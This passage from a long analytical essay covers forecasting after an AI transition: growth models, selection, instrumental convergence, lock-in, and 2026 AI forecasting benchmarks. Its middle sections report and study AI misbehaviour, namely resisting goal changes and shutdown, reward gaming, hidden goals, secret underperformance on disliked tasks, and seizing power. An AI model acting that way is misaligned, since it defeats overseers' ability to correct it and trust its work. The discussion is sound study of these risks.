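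Caplan also doubted that the economy could double every month. An economy is more complex than a printer, and he expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to shortages of raw materials. If ems were bad at any essential task, everyone would have to wait for slow biological humans to do it.

Caplan found a different problem in Hanson's hope that humans would live comfortably on their investments. Ems run so fast that many generations would pass in one human year. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk over a hundred generations is about 40 percent, which is Caplan's figure for a single human year. Hanson expected humans to keep their property because ems would rely on the same laws and financial systems. That may be true of any one generation, but the rules would have to last through a hundred generations for the prediction to hold for a year.

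The book is only a partial test of forecasting without human data, because ems are human minds. They think faster and can be copied, but they still have human motives. Hanson's analogies with human behaviour would have no basis for a mind that did not start as a copy of a person, but the argument about wages would be just as strong.

### Growth models with automated labour

More recent models cover any machines that take over human tasks, rather than emulated brains specifically. Trammell and Korinek find that, under a wide range of assumptions, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the share of income that goes to workers. Wages could rise or fall, depending on factors such as the importance of natural resources.

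How much growth rises depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below one, tasks are like links in a chain, so strengthening some of them helps only until the others give way. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share $s$ of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

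$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

They estimate that tasks people could do at a computer account for about a third of the economy. With $s = 1/3$, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 38 |
| 1 | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a gain of just under a fifth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. A forecaster could not tell from this range alone whether infinitely good machines would make the world slightly or vastly richer.

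In a second exercise, Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over time, letting automation speed up research as well as production. In private business as a whole, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If this continues, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the computer industry the gap has been 9.5 points. If machines everywhere improved that quickly, income would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. (As with the hyperbolas fitted to past growth, the infinity isn't literal.)

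These figures are provisional. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quotes an earlier draft, in which the slower version made output 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. By late March, that figure had fallen to 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti also asked ChatGPT how quickly past tasks were automated, a step they describe as "heroic".

Very different futures can look the same for a long time, which is a harder problem for forecasters. Jones and Tonetti ran the slower version three times. In one run machines eventually do every task, in another they never do the last 3 percent, and in the third the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. With full automation, growth eventually explodes. If people keep the last 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people themselves improve,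 assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. But the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so forecasters could score well every year until 2100 and still not know which future they were in.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Rewiring is on the list because it is hard for machines, and sport because human spectators want to watch human players. If machines did most of the spending after a transition, bottlenecks that depend on human tastes might disappear even if machines never learned to do the work.

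Critics doubt that the bottlenecks will hold even until then. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks and projects a century-old trend of slow automation onto those that remain. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will be general enough to break that trend and expects growth of at least 30 percent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

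More data may not settle the matter quickly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether AI research could speed itself up without more computer chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms $A$ improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where $K$ is computing power for research and $L$ is the thinking done by people and AI. The number $\phi$ reflects whether ideas get easier or harder to find, $\lambda$ allows for waste when many researchers work at once, and $\theta$ is a constant. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so $L$ grows along with $A$.

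If thinking can easily replace computing power ($\sigma > 1$), progress explodes when $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it can't ($\sigma < 1$), progress explodes only when $\phi > 1$, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this implausible.

They estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of four AI companies. One version of the model gave 2.58 and the other gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version counts raw computing power. It became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more of it, which suggests that computing power and researchers can replace each other. The second counts experiments close to the size of the best current models. These became more expensive relative to researchers' pay because the models grew so quickly, so the same spending suggests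 that companies need both. Each version has some evidence in its favour, and they imply opposite forecasts.

Models can also produce explosive growth when two processes reinforce each other. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating either data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both makes output infinite in finite time. A forecaster who studied each trend separately would miss this.

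Some economists therefore present scenarios instead of forecasts. Korinek and colleagues put three sets of assumptions about AI into one model and found that output in 2030 would be 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than without AI. They give the scenarios no probabilities, so nobody will be able to score them for accuracy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) likewise assumes a schedule for automation and describes the largest real-world uncertainty as "an input, not a result". Such models are useful for working out what follows from assumptions about AI, but the assumptions have to come from outside the models.

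### Forecasting by selection

A forecaster who can't tell what most agents want may still be able to tell which kinds will become common. Consider the two kinds of investor again. Suppose 99 percent of wealth belongs to agents whose holdings grow by 3 percent a year, and 1 percent to agents who reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent. The patient agents will own half of all wealth after $t$ years, where

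$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.03}\right)^t = 99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 70$$

The forecast doesn't depend on why they save. They might love money, fear the future or follow a badly written instruction. The economy as a whole also comes to grow faster, even if no agent changes its habits. If $g$ is each agent's growth rate and we weight agents by wealth, the average rises at a speed equal to the variance:

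$$\frac{d\bar{g}}{dt} = \text{Var}(g)$$

If every agent is a copy of one program with the same habits, the variance is zero, so selection has no effect. The forecast also fails if agents don't keep their habits, or if somebody taxes the fast-growing ones until they grow no faster than the rest.

On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, Hanson described game theory as one part of a broader study of competition, for which there are billions of years of evidence. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning on a cosmic scale. It models "grabby" civilisations, which spread through space, visibly change the regions they occupy and stop only when they meet one another.

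They call individual motives "mostly irrelevant" and don't claim that most civilisations want to expand. On Earth, species, cultures and organisations have tended to move into empty territory when they could, and selection has favoured behaviour that helped them do it. Even if very few civilisations ever start to spread, those few could end up with most of the universe.

The model has three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from what we can observe:

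- **How the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time.** If life has to get through $n$ very unlikely steps, the chance that it has done so by time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. Earth's history suggests that $n$ is somewhere between 3 and 12. With their middle value of 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.
- **How often they appear.** Hanson and colleagues treat the present date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. They argue that it counts as evidence even if our own descendants never expand.
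- **How fast they spread.** We see none in the sky. If a civilisation a billion light years away spread at half the speed of light, people here could watch it coming for a billion years. At 90 percent of the speed of light, they would have only about 110 million years. Seeing nothing therefore suggests that grabby civilisations, if they exist, move very fast.

From this, Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The model also explains why we seem to have arrived so early in the universe's history. Later, no empty space would be left for a species like ours to evolve in.

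This is a very detailed forecast about minds nobody knows anything about, but it rests on very little evidence. A single date and an empty sky fix two of its three unknowns. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions what the empty sky shows, because machines might expand in ways that are hard to see from a distance. Hanson and colleagues had considered a similar possibility. If the changes are subtle, they predict, expansion is slower and its borders form long circular arcs in the sky, which astronomers could look for.

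In a related prediction from 1998, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. But he suspected that there might not be several competing agents, and selection requires them.

Dan Clemmensen, another member of the Extropians list, made that objection to Hanson, who had offered a paper as an example of mathematical predictions about life after the singularity. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen replied that the paper's conclusions depended on two unsupported assumptions: that superintelligences want to expand and that there is more than one of them. He suggested that a superintelligence might read the same paper, foresee the competition and conclude that all such minds would rather merge.

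Hanson and colleagues accept that wide enough coordination could stop the spread, but they think the distances in space make this difficult. This argument is strong for galaxies, where messages take thousands or millions of years, but much weaker for Earth, where a signal can reach the other side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second. If one agent gained control of Earth before any expansion began, it could set the rules for every ship that left, and forecasters would then need to know what that agent wanted.

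## Forecasts built on what the new agents want

If one agent could arrange the world however it liked, its goals would be the best guide to how the world turned out. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom built a forecasting method on this idea and called it the track hypothesis.

### A few possible destinations

Bostrom expected people to influence what the first superintelligences value, because people will build them or become them. Unless the builders made a serious mistake, their machines would share their values and keep them. He saw no reason why intelligence alone would lead a machine to replace its makers' goals with nobler ones. Forecasters could therefore list the values that many of the most influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an attractor, the state of the world containing as much as possible of whatever that value favours.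 Once events were heading towards one attractor, they would continue until the agents had rearranged all the matter within their reach.

This replaces an open question about the whole future with a short list of possibilities, each of which a forecaster can give a probability. The forecasts might also improve as they look further ahead, whereas Tetlock's experts lost skill over long ranges. On a track, the final outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, much as Deep Blue's wins are easier to predict than its moves.

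Bostrom admitted that a forecaster could know the agents' goal and still know little about the world they would build to achieve it. Even if the agents wanted only pleasure, it might be very hard to work out which physical structures produce the most of it. The answer could be a few enormous minds or trillions of tiny ones. A forecaster could be confident that today's cities would disappear without knowing what would replace them.

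The list also stays short only if each agent wants one thing. People usually want several, and a machine that shared their values would have to balance them. If the weights vary in steps of 10 percent, three values can be mixed in 66 ways and five values in 1,001. Many of these mixtures might lead to similar worlds, but a forecaster would have to know the weights to be sure.

### Predicting means without knowing ends

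In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers know how to give it a goal, forecasters can base predictions on who is building it and what they want. If engineers copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives, as Hanson's ems would. If its goals are unknown, forecasters can consider what would be useful for almost any goal.

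Bostrom thought forecasters might need the last method because intelligence reveals so little about goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, but it would still have reason to stay switched on until it finished. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means.

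The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already worked through the main steps. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, begins with a system that has a goal and can change its own design:

1. The system studies how it works and improves itself, because a better version would achieve more.
2. It clarifies its goals, because it has to know what counts as better.
3. It expresses those goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and tries to choose whatever has the highest expected value.
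4. It protects the function from changes, and protects the way it measures success from corruption.
5. It protects itself from harm.
6. It acquires resources and uses them efficiently.

Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) illustrates the need for a utility function with a chess program whose owners also want it to play draughts. The program must weigh wins at one game against wins at the other. If it gives a chess win 3 points and a draughts win 1, it will give up two draughts wins for one chess win. If somebody then offers to rewrite it so that it values only draughts wins, the program has a reason to refuse, because the new version would stop playing chess and the current function counts that as a heavy loss.

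Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced systems of any design unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word was misleading. People don't have a drive to fill in tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

He also listed cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others check that it had done so, in order to make deals with agents that would not otherwise trust it. It might also delete part of its utility function if that part was never likely to matter enough to justify the resources needed to store it. The first case is a problem for forecasters, because agents might change their goals just when they start bargaining.

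Vinge worried that if minds could merge and divide, there would be no lasting leaders to ask forecasting questions about. Stable goals could still give forecasters something to track. Bostrom suggested that in such a population it may make more sense to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Forecasters could then ask whether agents with a particular goal still controlled a region's resources, even if the individual minds had changed many times.

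### From useful to likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that many of these means would be useful to have but denies that agents will therefore pursue them. Becoming a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he says, but he is not at all likely to try, because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be foolish to spend a year acquiring resources first.

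One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that it would always do so. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that getting resources has few drawbacks is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a fair objection to arguments about unlimited power, but it has less force when the resource is electricity, because every computation uses some.

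Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He imagines picking its desires at random and works out which choices they would favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

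Even a real bias can be almost useless to a forecaster. Suppose an agent has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, and the other two each lead to one of four outcomes at random. Suppose also that the value the agent puts on each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it tends to be near the middle, and the certain option is more likely than either gamble to be the best or the worst. The certain option is best about 40 percent of the time, and each gamble about 30 percent. A forecaster who knew these figures would have an expected Brier score of 0.2202, compared with 0.2222 for one who gave each option a one-third chance, which is a skill score of about 0.01.

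The bias towards actions that leave more choices for later can be much larger. If one final state lies behind the left door and three lie behind the right, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent goes right 75 percent of the time. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021 and applied it to shutdown. An agent that shuts down stays in one state for ever, while an agent that keeps running can reach many, so most ways of assigning rewards to the states favour staying on.

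Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests this argument by adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If we put 100 such states behind a third door, the same counting gives a 96 percent chance that the agent picks Dreamland. By this reasoning, we could make dangerous machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would presumably notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as one option. The number of states, on which the argument about shutdown depends, would then no longer predict what the agent will do.

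Thorstad also questions whether an agent could easily have ended up with any of the other possible sets of values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street is unlikely to rob, blackmail or murder her instead, even though most ways of shuffling how much they value these four actions would favour a crime. Their upbringing made some values far more probable than others, and training does the same for machines.

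This is a strong objection to predicting a particular model's behaviour by counting possible goals. Forecasters who know how developers trained a model should use that information. Counting is more defensible when they know nothing about the agents' origins, but the result then depends on how they divide the world into states.

Some philosophers reject individual steps in the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. Gallow's results suggest the opposite, because an agent that foresees a change in its goals will usually prefer the future without that change. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that claims of convergence need an account of what it means to "promote"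 a goal, and questions whether existing accounts support the dangerous versions of those claims.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but forecasters usually need to establish less than that. Thorstad separates three claims: that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents are likely to pursue those things, and that they are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He compares the second to wanting a monthly salary and the third to wanting to rule the world. A forecaster who expects machine-run companies to compete for electricity needs only the second claim.

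### When power is worth having

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much of the idea survives these criticisms. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, including gambles between results. Under several definitions of "wider", an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

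An example based on Tarsney's proof shows why. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An easily pleased agent considers three outcomes perfect (worth 1) and one worthless (worth 0), while a fussy agent considers only one perfect and the other three worthless.

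| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 0.83 |
| Fussy | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easily pleased agent picks the veto and the fussy one picks the boost. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict which option an agent will pick, even if both kinds obviously want power.

The problem disappears when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. That includes everything either agent could want. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents that maximise expected utility would take it unless it cost too much or they were already likely to get what they wanted. (Tarsney assumes that agents do maximise expected utility, and doubts the usual argument that competition would force them to.)

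Convergence predicts much less in a world of many powers, where nobody can get close to absolute control and trying is dangerous. Even there, one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. In a group of friends who would each accept anyone's choice of pizza, for example, every friend has absolute power over the toppings.

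Forecasters can therefore make only conditional predictions. Agents with long-term goals will probably try to keep running and secure the resources they need when this requires little sacrifice. Such an agent will be most likely to seek control over everything when it could actually get it. To predict much more, forecasters have to know something about the agents' goals.

### Can anyone know the goals beforehand?

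AI companies now publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, which nobody had in 1998. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Both broadly describe models that help people with what they ask for, within limits the company sets.

If training produced machines that work towards what people ask for, many human regularities would survive the transition. Machines might choose every step, but forecasters could still learn a lot from what people tend to ask for. Surveys of voters and customers would still be useful even if machines did all the work.

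Documents like these are less helpful for making exact predictions, because some of their guidance is very general. Forecasters can easily check whether a model follows a rule about the format of an answer, but two forecasters who have both read that a model should be honest and kind may disagree about what it will do when a patient's family asks it to hide a diagnosis.

How useful such a document is also depends on how often training works. Suppose a model has two possible actions and its published values clearly favour one of them. With probability $q$ training has worked and the model takes that action. Otherwise, it is equally likely to take either. The forecaster should then give the favoured action a probability of

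$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

and the expected skill, compared with always answering 50 percent, is $q^2$. If training works 90 percent of the time, the document gives a skill of 0.81. If it works half the time, the skill is only 0.25. A forecaster who trusts the document more than it deserves will do worse than this.

The evidence on $q$ is mixed. Thorstad reviews cases in which developers rewarded something that only roughly matched what they wanted. They wanted one system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it based on how high the top of the red brick was when it let go. The system learned to turn the brick upright and let it fall. Researchers rewarded another agent for leaving as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

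An agent can also do well in training and still learn the wrong goal. One agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as it could, and in new places it destroyed the forest.

Failures of this second kind are worse for forecasters, who can't predict them from the agent's record. Suppose training works 95 percent of the time in familiar situations but only half the time in new ones. In a new situation, a forecaster who still uses the first figure would give the favoured action a 97.5 percent chance, when its true chance is 75 percent. The expected Brier score would be 0.238, a skill of only 0.05, while someone who knew the second figure would have a skill of 0.25.

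Thorstad thinks more capable models are much less likely to go wrong in these ways. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as models learn from a wider range of situations. Language models also understand moral instructions. He asked an older one, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons.

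This shows that the model could identify what people would want. An answer in a conversation is weaker evidence of what a model will do when given a task, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

Ordinary scoring might not expose a hidden goal either. A model might complete 15 percent of the very hard tasks people give it, but secretly make less effort on work it objects to and complete only 10 percent of that. Someone who forecast a 15 percent chance of success on each task it objects to would have an expected Brier score of 0.0925, compared with 0.0900 for someone who knew the true rate. The difference is tiny because both forecasters expect most attempts to fail. The forecasts could look fine for months while the model was working against its users.

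All of the real examples come from systems that people trained and supervised. After a transition, machines might train their successors and face situations that no test covered. Published values would be least reliable in those situations, and human base rates would help least.

### Could the future become easier to predict?

Most of the arguments so far have been about how much forecasting skill a transition would destroy, but a transition could also make some features of the world far more predictable than they have ever been. This could happen if the new agents kept their goals for thousands of years and had the power to enforce them.

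Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes have any real chance of happening. They focus on whether such institutions are feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to build them.

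Their argument starts with exact copying. A digital mind could be stored and restarted whenever a hard case came up, whereas the writers of the Bible still influence people but can't be asked about a new technology. Storage errors would be easy to correct by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a bit independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong by the end of a year, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also have to spread them around the world.

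Preserving a goal has no effect unless someone acts on it. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials with their own ambitions, and eventually had to hand power to a successor. An institution staffed by AI systems that shared its goals would avoid both problems. Finnveden and colleagues also discuss states that fell to outsiders, such as the Aztec empire after about a century and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. A world government would not face this threat because it would have no foreign enemies.

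Many of these causes of change are human regularities. Rulers die, generations replace one another, and armies change sides. If machines made those patterns disappear, base rates for coups and successions would fail because such events had become rarer. (Removing old age might matter less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg that suggests the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years without it.)

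The effect on forecasts depends on how often something disrupts the feature in question. If disruptions arrive at random at a constant rate of $r$ a year, the chance that the feature lasts $t$ years without one is

$$P = e^{-rt}$$

This is the reverse of the calculation Tetlock's specialists had to make when they added up small yearly risks.

| Average time between disruptions | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Time until the chance falls to half |
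|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.7% | almost zero | 14 years |
| 200 years | 61% | 0.7% | 139 years |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 6,900 years |

Suppose human politics disrupts some feature about once every 200 years. If machines made everything happen ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the disruptions would come about every 20 years, and forecasters would be in the first row. If machines also built a very stable institution, forecasters could be in the last row. The transition could shorten the prediction horizon or lengthen it enormously, depending on what happens to $r$.

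Faster change could even push people towards stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if wars and shifts of power happened at the speed of machine thought, biological humans might live through a lot of turmoil in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to live out their natural lives would have to make society much more stable, and extending that stability for longer might then take little extra effort.

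Nor would they need a perfect institution at the start. Suppose the rate of disruption begins at one in 200 years and each generation of improvements halves it every 50 years. The expected number of disruptions over all future time is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{200}\,2^{-t/50}\,dt = \frac{50}{200\ln 2} \approx 0.36$$

so the chance that none ever happens is $e^{-0.36}$, or about 70 percent. Lock-in could also arrive by accident if the world keeps changing until it reaches a state that doesn't change. With a 0.1 percent chance of this each year, it would have happened with 63 percent probability after a thousand years and 99 percent after five thousand.

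### What could break a lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues' strongest conclusions assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution, or that it already dominates everyone else. It could then watch for people building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found rivals in space. Tarsney's results also matter most when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. Both methods therefore work best if one agent or alliance gets control. Forecasters could then predict a great deal from its goals, and might be able to do so for a long time. If several powers remain, forecasters would also have to predict their wars and bargains, and would learn more from studying selection than from any one agent's goals.

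Goals could drift even without a rival. A machine has to keep learning to act competently, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, new knowledge could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting systems to an earlier version and having unchanged copies supervise the experienced ones. Many systems could also vote on hard decisions. Voting works when mistakes are independent, but if the same argument misleads every copy, the majority will be wrong too.

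An institution that was worried enough could stop research in philosophy, or even all technological progress. This would make the future more predictable by preventing the discoveries that Popper thought made history unpredictable, but it would also leave the institution less able to deal with anything it hadn't foreseen.

The separate risks add up, so the largest one matters most. If drift alone would disrupt the institution once in 10,000 years, the institution has a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If rivals would also disrupt it once in 500 years, the combined rate is 0.0021 a year, and that chance falls to 12 percent.

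Nobody could confirm the lower rate by observation, either. An institution that had survived a century without a disruption might still face as many as three per century, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one per 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without a disruption. Until then, the forecast would rest on engineering arguments about error correction and supervision. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information solid but are less certain about keeping AI systems loyal. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could decide the long-run future, and calls the earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

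Even if lock-in is certain, people living before it may not know which state the world will end up in. Suppose five outcomes are equally likely, and whichever wins has a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. A forecaster today could give any one of them only an 18 percent chance of both winning and lasting that long. Someone living just after the lock-in could give the winner a 90 percent chance of lasting. Most of the gain in predictability would therefore go to later forecasters, unless people today could find out which goals were likely to win.

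Those later forecasters might not need much skill. When a feature almost never changes, the rule that tomorrow will be like today is right nearly every time, and an expert can hardly improve on it. The prediction horizon would be thousands of years measured against equal probabilities, but close to zero measured against that rule.

A lock-in might also settle only a few questions. An institution could guarantee that people choose their government by voting but leave them free to vote however they liked. Forecasters could then be almost certain that people would hold an election a thousand years from now, but have no idea who would win it.

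## AI systems as forecasters

If machines run most of the world, people could leave the forecasting to machines too. Vinge's argument about lesser minds predicting greater ones would have much less force against an AI forecaster as capable as the agents it studied. In 2026, AI systems became roughly as good as skilled human forecasters, though on questions about a world that people still mostly run.

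### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a research process and gives it tools such as web search. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten tried FutureSearch's forecaster, asking how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents, each working on part of the problem, and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7 percent and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8.

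Its reasoning was that several things all had to happen. A treatment would have to work against more than 200 viruses, get through trials in time, and win over people who don't much mind having a cold. Someone would also have to measure the result. If there were four such steps, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

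The Forecasting Research Institute describes a similar process at another company, Cassi AI. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, collects recent material, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters disagree. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of $n$ forecasts $p_i$ and $o$ is the outcome, then

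$$(\bar{p}-o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2 - \text{Var}(p)$$

Suppose three models give 50, 70 and 90 percent to an event that happens. Their squared errors average 0.117, but the average forecast of 70 percent has a squared error of 0.09. Averaging would not help if the three were copies that gave the same answer. Some developers combine models from different companies, which makes useful disagreement more likely.

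AI systems have their clearest advantage in using base rates. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He reversed that view in his newsletter, Telling the Future, in August 2026. He now thought that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can look up a historical rate for almost every part of a question. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville still finds that such systems sometimes misapply probability, put too much weight on their own reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

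Developers can also erase what a system has learned from a question and run it again, which they can't do with a person who has seen the answer. According to the Hindustan Times, they give the system a snapshot of past data, change its instructions, and see whether it would have forecast an old event better.

### The record in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The rest are market questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are.

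ForecastBench converts Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index on which higher is better:

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{BS}}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 50. The figures below are from Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The last column converts them back.

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
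|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
| Always 50 percent | 50 | 0.25 |

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent. These results don't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, but failing to find a difference would have been surprising a year earlier.

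The Metaculus Cup compares people and machines more directly, because both answer the same questions over the same months. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs it each season. The summer questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants earned points for forecasting accurately and for doing so early. Hundreds took part, and AI systems finished first, second and fifth when the contest ended on 5 September.

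Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI winning at 15 percent.

Luck matters a lot in a contest with about fifty questions. Preseen's system came third in the spring but had dropped to around 40th partway through the summer. Only two of the spring's top ten finishers were in the top ten at that point. The human entrants also may not have been the best in the world. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches, which seems fair, though a system much worse than good human forecasters would be unlikely to win even one.

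### The 2024 baseline and the market price

ForecastBench's human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have been answering different questions since then. ForecastBench adjusts for differences in difficulty, but the institute acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. The institute planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

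Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although much of their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but it is right that the test put the superforecasters at a disadvantage against the AI systems.

The other main objection is that ForecastBench shows every forecaster a recent market price on market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the accuracy of 527 entries with the market's. 442 were demonstrably worse, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. This standard is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, while the price shown to forecasters is ten days older.

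Most of the baseline models' skill on these questions came from the price. Their score rose from 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50 percent, to 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by using the price itself as their forecast.

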